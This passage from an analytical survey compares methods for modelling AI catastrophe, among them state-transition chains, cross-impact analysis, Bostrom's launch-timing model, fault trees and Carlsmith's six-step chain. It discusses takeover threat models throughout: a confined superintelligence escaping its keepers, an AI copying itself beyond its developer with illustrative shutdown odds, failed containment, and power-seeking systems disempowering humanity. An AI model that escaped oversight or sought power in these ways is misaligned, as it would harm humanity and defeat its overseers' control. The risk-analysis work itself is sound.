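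*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. It also stresses that the risk comes from many agents rather than from one agent causing one defining event. Such a flowchart helps show where someone might intervene, for example by securing people's incomes after they lose their jobs. But its arrows can make drift look like a series of distinct events, when the conditions in all the boxes would be partly true at the same time for years.

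### People who push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that these two scenarios portray people as too passive. He says both use only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. A society that saw itself losing control would probably argue, organize and fight, and he thinks both scenarios are improbable as written because they show very little of this.

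The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries, and she mentions negative feedback that eventually fails to contain the damage. In one of her examples, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and ask directly whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Both accounts therefore include resistance, but it keeps failing. Jedlička could more fairly say that neither explores the cases where it succeeds.

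He proposes several mechanisms that could send events in different directions:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and expectations about AI could have similar effects.
- Groups organize for and against a technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters struck for limits on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI, facing movements of people it has displaced.
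- Early choices become hard to undo. In Britain an act of 1846 settled a contest between railway gauges, and decisions about training data or whether to release models openly may likewise affect many later systems.
- Countries adopt AI at different speeds under different institutions. Jedlička thinks that the European Union's protections for workers might soften job losses that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.
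- People form attachments to AI, but they also react against anything that seems to limit their freedom. The first response could create support for AI, the second a backlash.

From these he concludes that writers should model the future of AI as "branching sociotechnical pathways", in which social reactions and technical developments redirect one another. He coins the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of superintelligence, possibly before anyone builds it. Predictions of superintelligence could even help prevent it, if fear of the technology leads governments to stop its development.

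This is a good argument against treating gradual disempowerment as a single path, but it does little to show which path is likely. Jedlička admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. Without one, the claim that people might become attached to AI and might also rebel against it is compatible with almost any future. His historical cases are also mixed. He writes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow.

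Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by arguing that AI would remove the means by which resistance has worked. Striking has little effect on an employer who no longer needs workers, and a government with automated police does not have to worry that its officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. Jedlička's branches are open if people organize while employers and states still depend on them, but the pessimistic account becomes much more plausible if they wait until the damage is obvious. The screenwriters' strike shows that some resistance comes early, but one industry's contract is weak evidence about whether whole countries would act in time.

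### Two of Tegmark's worlds

Two of the worlds on Tegmark's list look especially unstable. In "Enslaved God", where people confine a superintelligence and use it, the obvious threats are sudden. The AI might escape, its keepers might turn on one another, or a rival might build its own. If each threat independently has a 1% chance of ending this world in any decade, the chance of getting through a decade is 0.99^3, or about 97%. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 23 decades, a third of the time it would take with one threat.

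The keepers could try to lower these odds with the methods Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, such as testing, resetting and supervising their AI. But those methods are designed mainly for systems of about human ability. A tester at least as capable as the AI can tell whether a test looks real and whether an action would do harm, but people guarding a superintelligence don't have that advantage. The surest way to make this world safe would be to give the AI goals its keepers trusted. They would then no longer need to confine it, and the world would turn into something else, perhaps a dictatorship with a loyal AI or the rule of a benevolent one.

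A world in which people keep a superintelligent AI under control could also drift. The keepers would have a strong incentive to follow the AI's advice, since it would usually be better than their own judgment, and after some decades they might be approving plans that none of them could check. A list of endpoints would still classify this world as one where people are in charge.

In "Libertarian Utopia", where peace depends on property rights, the main threat is drift. Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%, and that human wealth grows by 2% a year and AI wealth by 10%. After 30 years humans own a little under half. After a century they are about seven times richer than when they started but own less than 0.5% of all wealth, even though nobody has stolen anything. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it becomes absolute if AIs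 bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people who own neither can pay.

MacAskill suggests this world might last if defending property becomes much easier than seizing it. Whoever owns something at the start could then keep it indefinitely, so the first division of resources would matter enormously. But owners can still sell, and poor families may have to. Tegmark's version bans sales to non-humans in its human-only zones, but somebody has to enforce the ban for as long as AIs want to buy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that a libertarian group might want to create very long-lasting constraints against interference with people's freedom. AIs built to enforce such rules might protect the zones for thousands of years, though a permanent enforcer fits poorly with the idea of a world that nobody rules.

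People without land could also reject the result. In one of Jedlička's branches, they would organize while their labour or votes still counted and force a redistribution of what the AIs owned. That would overturn a world founded on property rights and might leave most of its people better off.

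## Diagrams of states and transitions, with a worked example

A world's chance of surviving each decade gives an idea of how long it might last, but not of what would replace it. A state-transition diagram shows what could come next, with boxes for states and arrows for the transitions between them. The arrows can lead back to a state the world has already left, as when governments agree to halt an AI race and later resume it.

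Once every arrow has a probability, we can calculate with the diagram. The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied such processes in the early 20th century. The world moves in steps, which could be years or decades. For each state, the modeller gives the chance of staying there and the chance of moving to each other state in one step. These chances must sum to 1, because the world must be in one of the states. They depend only on the present state, not on how the world got there. In an absorbing state such as extinction, the chance of staying is 1.

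### An invented race

Consider a world with four possible states. In Race, developers are competing to build superintelligence. In Agreement, governments have agreed to limit the competition. In Good, there is a superintelligence that people are glad to have, and in Bad, there has been a catastrophe. Good and Bad are absorbing, which means the world never leaves them. The world starts in Race, and the table gives two models of how it might move from there. The numbers are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

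| Present state | To Race | To Agreement | To Good | To Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: Race | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model 1: Agreement | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2: Race | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 2: Agreement | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let r be the chance that a world now in Race eventually ends in Good, and a the same chance for a world now in Agreement. In Model 1, a world in Race has a 0.1 chance of going straight to Good. It has a 0.2 chance of entering Agreement, where its chance of ending well becomes a, and a 0.5 chance of staying in Race, where its chance is still r. The remaining 0.2 leads to Bad and adds nothing. The same reasoning for Agreement gives a second equation:

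r = 0.5r + 0.2a + 0.1

a = 0.1r + 0.6a + 0.2

Collecting terms gives r = 0.4a + 0.2 and a = 0.25r + 0.5, so r = 4/9 (about 0.444) and a = 11/18 (about 0.611). In Model 2 the equations are r = 0.5r + 0.4a and a = 0.3r + 0.4a + 0.2, so r is again 4/9 and a = 5/9. A forecaster who reported only how things would end would give a 44% chance of Good and a 56% chance of Bad under both models.

Suppose a government can adopt only one of two policies. The first makes agreements easier to reach, adding 0.1 to the chance of entering Agreement and taking 0.1 from the chance of staying in Race. The second, perhaps a strict inspection regime, stops agreements from breaking down, which adds the whole chance of relapsing into Race to the chance of staying in Agreement. Solving the equations again with the new numbers gives the chance of ending in Good under each policy.

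| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Easier to reach agreement | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| No relapse | 0.467 | 0.533 |

Making agreement easier is slightly better in Model 1, and preventing relapse is clearly better in Model 2. Two advisers using different models could therefore agree on the odds of a good ending and still give the government opposite advice, and each would be right if their model were correct.

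Larger models need a more compact method. Let the matrix Q hold the chances of moving among the states that are not absorbing, and let R hold the chances of moving from those states to the absorbing ones. In Model 1, Q has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), and R has the rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). The matrix Qⁿ gives the chances of being in Race or Agreement after n steps. Adding Qⁿ over every n from zero upwards gives the expected number of steps the world spends in each of them before it ends. This infinite sum equals (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by R gives the chance of ending in each absorbing state:

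B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

For a world that starts in Race, the row of (I − Q)⁻¹ is (2.22, 1.11) in Model 1. On average the world spends 2.22 steps in Race and 1.11 in Agreement, and its chance of ending in Good is 2.22 × 0.1 + 1.11 × 0.2, or 0.444 as before. In Model 2 the row is (3.33, 2.22), and the chance is 3.33 × 0 + 2.22 × 0.2, also 0.444. The entries in each row sum to the expected time before an end, which is about 3.3 steps in Model 1 and 5.6 in Model 2. If a step is five years, these times are about 17 and 28 years.

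The expected number of relapses is 1.11 × 0.1, or about 0.11, in Model 1 and 2.22 × 0.3, or about 0.67, in Model 2, so a ban on relapse would prevent six times as many in Model 2. With these numbers, the first policy does equally well in both models because two effects cancel exactly. In Model 2 it leads to more extra agreements because the world spends longer in Race, but each agreement is worth less because Race is less dangerous there and agreements break down more often.

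### From features to arrows

The four states in this example were chosen by hand. A planner who starts from a list of endpoints has a set of features instead, such as the answers to Tegmark's seven questions. Cross-impact balance analysis identifies which combinations of features are consistent and how the inconsistent ones might change. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published the method in 2006, and planners have since used it for subjects such as energy policy and carbon emissions.

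Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, summarizes Cross-Impact Balance in four steps. Analysts choose the factors that matter, then list the possible states of each. They score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other, usually from −3 to +3, by asking experts or consulting the literature. They then check every combination of states for consistency.

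To check whether a combination is consistent, the analysts take one factor at a time and add up the scores that the other factors' states in the combination give to each of its possible states. The combination is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, allowing for ties. Let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and let z_i be the state of factor i in the combination. Then, for every factor j and every alternative state l, the sum of C_ij(z_i, z_j) over all i must be at least the sum of C_ij(z_i, l) over all i.

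*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five acquaintances who each agree with a statement, disagree or have no view. Suppose Tom has no view, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to his total for agreeing, while Max's disagreement subtracts 2. His totals are therefore 1 for agreeing, 0 for having no view and −1 for disagreeing, so his lack of a view is inconsistent. Nancy's disagreement is inconsistent too. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In one, nobody has a view, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree.

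A consistent combination is similar to an absorbing state, because nothing inside it pushes it to change. The arrows start from the inconsistent combinations. If everyone under pressure switches to their highest-scoring opinion, Tom and Nancy start to agree, which changes Max's mind. Ray, who likes to contradict Max, then disagrees. Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen. After these five rounds, the group reaches the second consistent combination and stays there. An analysis of AI might replace the five people with the number of leading developers, the quality of treaty inspections and the level of trust between governments. A high score from good inspections to high trust would then be one reason for an agreement to last.

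The arrows also depend on a rule that the scores do not determine. Weimer-Jehle describes four: change every inconsistent factor at once, move each only to a neighbouring state, change only the factor under the most pressure, or change the factors in a fixed order, starting with the one that reacts fastest. All four lead to the same consistent combinations, but the number of starting points that lead to each combination can differ between rules, as can the loops in which a system cycles without settling. Probabilities based on the number of starting points would therefore partly reflect the choice of rule.

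*Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) joins the two methods. According to Zhao, its chain shows the routes by which a system reaches a consistent scenario, under fixed or random rules of change, but does not extend into future periods, so five rounds of adjustment among Tom and his friends do not represent five years. Zhao's alternative is to score a separate matrix for each period, pick the consistent scenario that the most starting points lead to, and link the chosen scenarios into a chain. Zhao admits that if the scores are symmetric, a very good scenario and a very bad one can tie, and the chain may jump from one to the other between neighbouring periods.

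The preprint *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) adds chance to the process. A single language model played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel agreed on 15 factors with three states each, giving more than 14 million combinations, and attached a confidence level to every score. A program then drew scores at random around the panel's values, more widely where confidence was low, and simulated many histories in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050, with random shocks.

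Counting how often one scenario follows another in runs like these would give the table of one-step probabilities that a Markov chain needs. But those probabilities would mostly reflect how unsure the panel was about its scores, and one language model played all five experts, so their opinions are not independent. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model breaks in which a system stops settling into its usual patterns, and the arrival of superintelligence might well be such a break.

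Another problem is that scores for promoting and hindering are not probabilities. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are problematic for assessing risk, where an estimate may exceed the true risk but should not fall below it. A consistency check can easily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because it discards combinations that are under pressure to change, and a world might be destroyed while passing briefly through one of them.

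### A published model of when to launch

Few published models of superintelligence have explicit transitions. An early one, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the risks that build up each year without superintelligence to the one-off risk of launching it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, that is when another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by only 0.1% of its value. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but called any such estimate very speculative.

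Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is much more detailed. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence in 2014, asks when launching it would be best for people who are alive today. He leaves aside future generations and more exotic considerations. In the Race example, only the ending counted, so the 2.2 extra steps in Model 2 made no difference. In Bostrom's models they would count as a loss, because about 170,000 people die every day during the delay.

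His simplest model amounts to a chain with three states for each person: alive before the launch, alive after it, and dead. Before the launch, a person's yearly chance of dying is about 1 in 40. After a successful launch it falls to 1 in 1,400, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, because the model assumes superintelligence would bring effective treatments for ageing. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a failure risk of x extends life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

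Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research continues. Let p be the risk today and k the rate at which it declines, so that the risk after t years is p·e^(−kt). Let m₀ and m₁ be the death rates before and after a successful launch. The waiting time that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With a 50% risk today and research that removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about 7.3 years, and the launch then takes place at a risk of just under 10%. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes 1% a year, the formula recommends launching at once, at a risk of 50%, because people would be dying faster than the launch was getting safer. Bostrom finds this pattern throughout his results. Long waits are best only when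 the initial risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

A more detailed version divides the future into phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that, during which safety progress slows in four stages. Progress is very rapid for the first few weeks or months, when researchers can first study the real system, then fast for about a year, moderate for several years, and very slow indefinitely after that. Since most of the safety gains come early, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years.

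In the most elaborate version, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this as a partially observed Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which somebody chooses an action at each step without seeing the true state. The model's state consists of the time elapsed and the decision-maker's beliefs about seven possible levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%. About every 18 days, the decision-maker either launches or waits. Each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, the system takes a safety test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

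The transitions between beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If all seven levels are equally likely at first, the average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Bostrom works backwards from the end of the period to find the best action for every combination of time and belief. In most cases the result is a short delay, or a longer one if the system was very dangerous to begin with.

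These transitions are explicit, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. But the model has only one decision-maker, so it has no states like Race or Agreement. Bostrom says he treats the launch date as if the world had a knob for it, and he lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could go wrong. In one, countries agree to pause and some cheat by moving their work into secret programs. That is a relapse from Agreement to Race, the transition that decided between the two policies in Model 2, and his equations leave it out. They also keep the death rate low forever after a successful launch, although a good world could drift.

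Bostrom's advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Better transition probabilities cannot resolve the part of any such disagreement that is about values. If extinction is bad mainly because it prevents all future lives, a few years of deaths from ageing count for much less against even a small launch risk, and the best launch date could be much later even if every arrow in the diagram stayed the same. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers or the formal apparatus, and stressed that it leaves out other important factors.

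### Missing data, missing history and the choice of boxes

A hospital can estimate a Markov chain for a disease by counting how many patients move from one stage to the next in a year, but nobody can count civilizations that have left an AI race. Records of arms control treaties might offer some guidance on how often agreements break down, though we can only guess whether AI treaties would behave like nuclear ones. The 4/9 in the invented example follows exactly from the numbers in the table, but real estimates of those numbers would be opinions.

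The second difficulty is the assumption that only the current state affects what happens next. After an agreement collapses, governments may trust each other less than before they signed it. A modeller can deal with this by splitting Race into two states, one for a world that has never had an agreement and one for a world that has lost one. Suppose that in Model 2 a relapse halves the chance of entering Agreement, from 0.4 to 0.2, and raises the chance of staying in Race by 0.2. The chance of ending in Good then falls from 44% to 40%. The same method works for probabilities that change over time. Race probably becomes more dangerous as AI improves, and Bostrom handles a similar problem by including elapsed time in his state. A modeller can add any history to the state in this way, but every split adds a row of probabilities to guess.

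Which situations the modeller groups into one box matters just as much. Suppose half the agreements in Model 1 are verified treaties that never break down, and the other half are informal understandings with a 0.2 chance of relapse at each step. The average is 0.1, as in the table. But the informal ones disappear faster, so the relapse rate among surviving agreements falls to about 8% in the second step and 7% in the third, while the model with a single box keeps it at 10% forever. Merging several states into one is safe only if they all have the same chances of moving to each of the other boxes. The merged box also hides the policy option of converting informal understandings into treaties.

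Calling Good absorbing is another choice of this kind. If Good instead had even a 1% chance per step of turning into Bad, with no way back, every policy would have zero chance of ending in Good. The useful question would then be how long Good lasts.

### Ranking policies without knowing the numbers

A defender of these models can reply that a government doesn't need exact probabilities to choose between two policies. It needs to know whether their ranking changes within the range of probabilities it considers plausible, which it can check with a sensitivity test, varying the inputs and recalculating. In Model 1, making agreement easier is the better policy when the chance of relapse is 0.1. Preventing relapse becomes better if that chance rises above 0.15 and the chance of staying in Agreement falls by the same amount. In Model 2, the ranking switches at 0.075, far below the 0.3 in the table.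 A government unsure whether the chance of relapse was 0.25 or 0.4 would still know which policy to choose in either model.

The government may also be unsure which model is right. If it tries to prevent relapse and Model 1 is correct, its chance of ending in Good is about one percentage point lower than if it had made agreement easier. If it makes agreement easier and Model 2 is correct, its chance is almost six points lower than if it had tried to prevent relapse. It should therefore try to prevent relapse unless it is more than 86% confident in Model 1. A government that cared only about the worst case would make agreement easier, because that guarantees a 47.6% chance of Good in both models, whereas trying to prevent relapse could result in a 46.7% chance.

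Bostrom's tables do this on a larger scale, with initial risks from 1% to 99%, many rates of safety progress, and different assumptions about how much people value later years of life. The finding that long delays are rarely best holds under most of these changes. This supports the finding better than any single row would, but only within his framework.

Modellers can also test some of the structure. Splitting Race as described above, so that a relapse halves the chance of a new agreement, does not change which policy is better in either model, although the better policy's lead in Model 1 shrinks from about one percentage point to half a point. Doubling the strength of the first policy does not change the ranking in Model 2 either, because it raises the chance of Good to only 50%, against 53% for preventing relapse. But these tests cover only the states and policies the modellers have thought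 of. If the real danger is that one company wins the race during negotiations and then dictates the terms of the agreement, varying the numbers in a diagram that has no state for this outcome will not reveal it.

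## Trees of branch points: what they compute and how they mislead

A tree starts from one situation and divides at each fork, and its branches never rejoin, so each path is a complete history. A world where a treaty has collapsed is on a different branch from a world that never had one, whereas a Markov chain would need a separate state for each. But ten successive two-way forks give 1,024 paths, so a published tree is readable only if its maker has left out most of the possible paths.

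Four kinds of tree look much the same on paper but answer different questions.

| Diagram | What happens at a fork | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | The reader answers a question about a world | What type of world it is |
| Event tree | Something happens or fails to happen, in order of time | How likely each ending is after a given event |
| Decision tree | Either chance or a decision-maker settles what comes next | Which choice is best on average |
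| Fault tree | A failure divides into the causes that could produce it | Which causes are enough for the failure, and how likely it is |

Fernando Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026) classifies the aftermath of superintelligence with a tree of six questions. Does anyone build superintelligence? Do people solve alignment, so that the AI has the aims they intended? Do they align it to an operator's wishes or to impersonal values? If they fail to align it, would the AI be fatal to humans? How many superintelligences are there? If nobody builds one, does lesser AI still automate almost all jobs? The answers lead to eight worlds. Two more branch directly from the present: a catastrophe in which an AI follows its operator's orders, and an international ban that Borretti calls "Butlerian Jihad", after the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

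No arrow in the diagram leads out of any of the ten worlds, but Borretti writes that one of them, the ban, may fail and put the world back at the start. Showing this in a tree would require copying the whole diagram below the failed ban, and allowing for two failures would turn ten final worlds into 30. A state-transition diagram could show it with one arrow from the ban back to the start.

The questions in a tree also need not follow the order of events. Borretti asks about alignment after superintelligence, although people would have to do much of the work on alignment first. He could reverse the two questions and still sort the worlds correctly. The probability of both would also stay the same, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B). If the chance of superintelligence is 60% and the chance of alignment given superintelligence is 50%, the chance of both is 30%, whichever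 question comes first. A planner therefore can't infer the order of events from a tree, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Forwards from an accident, backwards from a catastrophe

The order of events matters in an event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers start from an event, such as a nuclear reactor losing its coolant, then follow the successes and failures of safety systems and operators. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* would be one fork in such a tree.

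Suppose an AI copies itself onto computers outside the company that built it. The staff have a 0.8 chance of noticing within a day (all the numbers here are invented). If they notice, they have a 0.9 chance of shutting down every copy. If they don't, there is a 0.2 chance that somebody else will. The chance that copies are still running at the end is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 24%. Perfecting the shutdown procedure would cut this to 16%, and perfect monitoring would cut it to 10%. If both cost the same, the company should improve its monitoring.

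A fault tree starts at the other end, with the copies still running, and works backwards to the causes. Its forks are logic gates. Under an AND gate, the failure requires every cause below it, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probability for two independent causes is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), with another factor for each further cause. Engineers also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes sufficient for the failure.

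Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for the case where an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. At the top is an AND gate over six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a "seed" AI capable of it.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
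- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. Below them the tree divides further. For example, a seed AI might be an original design or an emulation of a human brain, and emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Barrett and Baum then attach interventions to the causes they might influence, including review boards for risky research, support for safety research and confinement of the AI. Review boards have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI because they might easily find a large dedicated project but miss one that grows out of existing networks. A planner can use the tree to work out what a policy would stop, but can't do that with an entry such as Tegmark's "Conquerors".

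The six conditions may not be separate lines of defense, because the same cause can defeat several of them. Suppose containment fails 30% of the time, and attempts to give the AI safe goals also fail 30% of the time. Both fail 9% of the time if the failures are independent, but that could rise to as much as 30% if the same careless developers cause both.

The choice of gate can matter even more. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction during its growth. They don't know whether one of these would be enough or whether an AI would need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 0.5⁴, about 6%, when any one measure is enough, and 1 − 0.5⁴, about 94%, when all four are necessary. Better estimates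 for each measure would do little to close that gap, which would require finding out how AI safety works.

AND and OR gates are easy to mix up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence requires both failures. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the first reading gives 75% and the second 25%. The second reading makes more sense, since an AI has to become superintelligent before a superintelligence can escape.

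The model uses only true and false values because Barrett and Baum thought that many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They presented the tree as a foundation for that work. The model is also limited because a fault tree divides the future into one failure and everything else. A world with no superintelligence, a flourishing world with a kind one, and a miserable surveillance state that has banned it would all count as avoiding the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum even assume, for the purposes of the model, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not a catastrophe in itself. Someone choosing among the worlds that avoid the catastrophe would still need a list that describes them.

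### A chain of six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) followed a single path through a tree and assigned a probability to each step. The report is about whether AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans.

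Carlsmith breaks the answer into six premises and assigns each a probability given that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying his numbers gives the last two columns below.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance that all are true so far | Chance that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
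| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The result is a risk of about 5%. Carlsmith would raise it by a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as those in which people build these systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note putting the risk above 10%. A revision that large would take only modest changes along the chain. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

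He did not claim much precision for the original figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The last column shows what an estimate of 5% leaves out. In the 35% case, nobody has been able to build the systems. In the 8% case, misaligned AI has done more than a trillion dollars of damage, several times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but people have kept control. Both count as "no catastrophe", but governments would prepare for them very differently.

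Readers can also update the estimate as steps in the chain come true. If someone builds such systems and the other numbers stay the same, the risk rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If misaligned systems then do a trillion dollars of damage, it rises to 38%. These figures are no more reliable than Carlsmith's guesses about a situation nobody has seen, but readers can compare them with events as they happen.

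Multiplying the six probabilities is less helpful for choosing what to do. Halving any of them halves the product, so the multiplication alone gives no reason to work on one premise over another. Two of the premises, about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems, describe conditions rather than events, so they have no particular date. A policymaker would have to add the possible actions, their costs and the time left to take them.

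### Learning before choosing

Forecasts often lack that last part. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change it. The report recommends conditional questions, such as how AI development would differ under different investments or diplomacy.

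A decision tree has chance forks, where the outcome is outside the decision-maker's control, and decision forks, where the decision-maker chooses an action. The analyst works backwards from the endings, taking the probability-weighted average of the branches' values at each chance fork and the value of the best option at each decision fork.

Suppose a government can deploy a superintelligence now or try to arrange a pause. The values in this example are invented, on a scale from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best. Deploying is worth 0.9 if alignment turns out to be easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The two are equally likely, so deploying now is worth 0.6 on average. A pause has a 0.9 chance of holding. If it collapses, the government deploys under the same uncertainty, which is again worth 0.6. If it holds, the government can wait longer, which is worth 0.7 whether alignment is easy or hard.

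If the government learns nothing during the pause, it will then wait, because 0.7 is better than 0.6, and the pause is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69. If research during the pause instead reveals how hard alignment is, the government deploys if alignment is easy, for 0.9, and waits if it is hard, for 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the pause is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

The extra 0.09 comes from learning before choosing. A list of final worlds leaves it out because the possible worlds are the same with or without the research. They are a good deployment, a bad deployment and a long wait. The research changes only the chance that the government picks the right one. Someone who ranked the three worlds and asked which to aim for would never consider the research, even though pausing with research is worth 0.09 more than pausing without it, which is itself worth 0.09 more than deploying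 now.

Research is rarely so reliable. If its verdict is right 80% of the time, deploying after a verdict of "easy" is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the whole pause is worth 0.726, a gain of just under 0.04. If the verdict is right less than two-thirds of the time, it is worth nothing. At 60%, for example, deploying after a verdict of "easy" is worth 0.66, so the government would wait whatever the verdict, even though the research had changed its beliefs.

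The example favors pausing because it assumes that a collapsed pause leaves the government no worse off than before. If a reckless rival gained ground during the pause, so that a collapse was worth only 0.4, the pause would need a better than even chance of holding to beat deploying now, or a better than two-in-three chance without the research. So the research also makes it worth trying a pause that is less likely to hold.

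A decision tree treats the pause's collapse as a chance event, although other governments would be deciding whether to keep to it. They might be more likely to break it after hearing that alignment was easy. If so, the research that helps the government choose would also shorten the time it has to choose, and an analyst would need to model the other governments' choices too.

### Choosing which branches to watch

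In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to work out what to look for when assessing the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They define a conditional tree as a simplified network of events that make a later outcome more or less likely.

The researchers interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause, and named earlier events that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose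 interview produced one of the most valuable questions. It turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these answers, along with rankings from colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to cut the set to 13, including two popular questions from outside the study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these 13, and 11 experts answered three or six each.

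The score measures how much the answer to a question would be expected to change someone's belief. Let U be extinction and c the event in question. For a belief that moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The question's value of information is the average of this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

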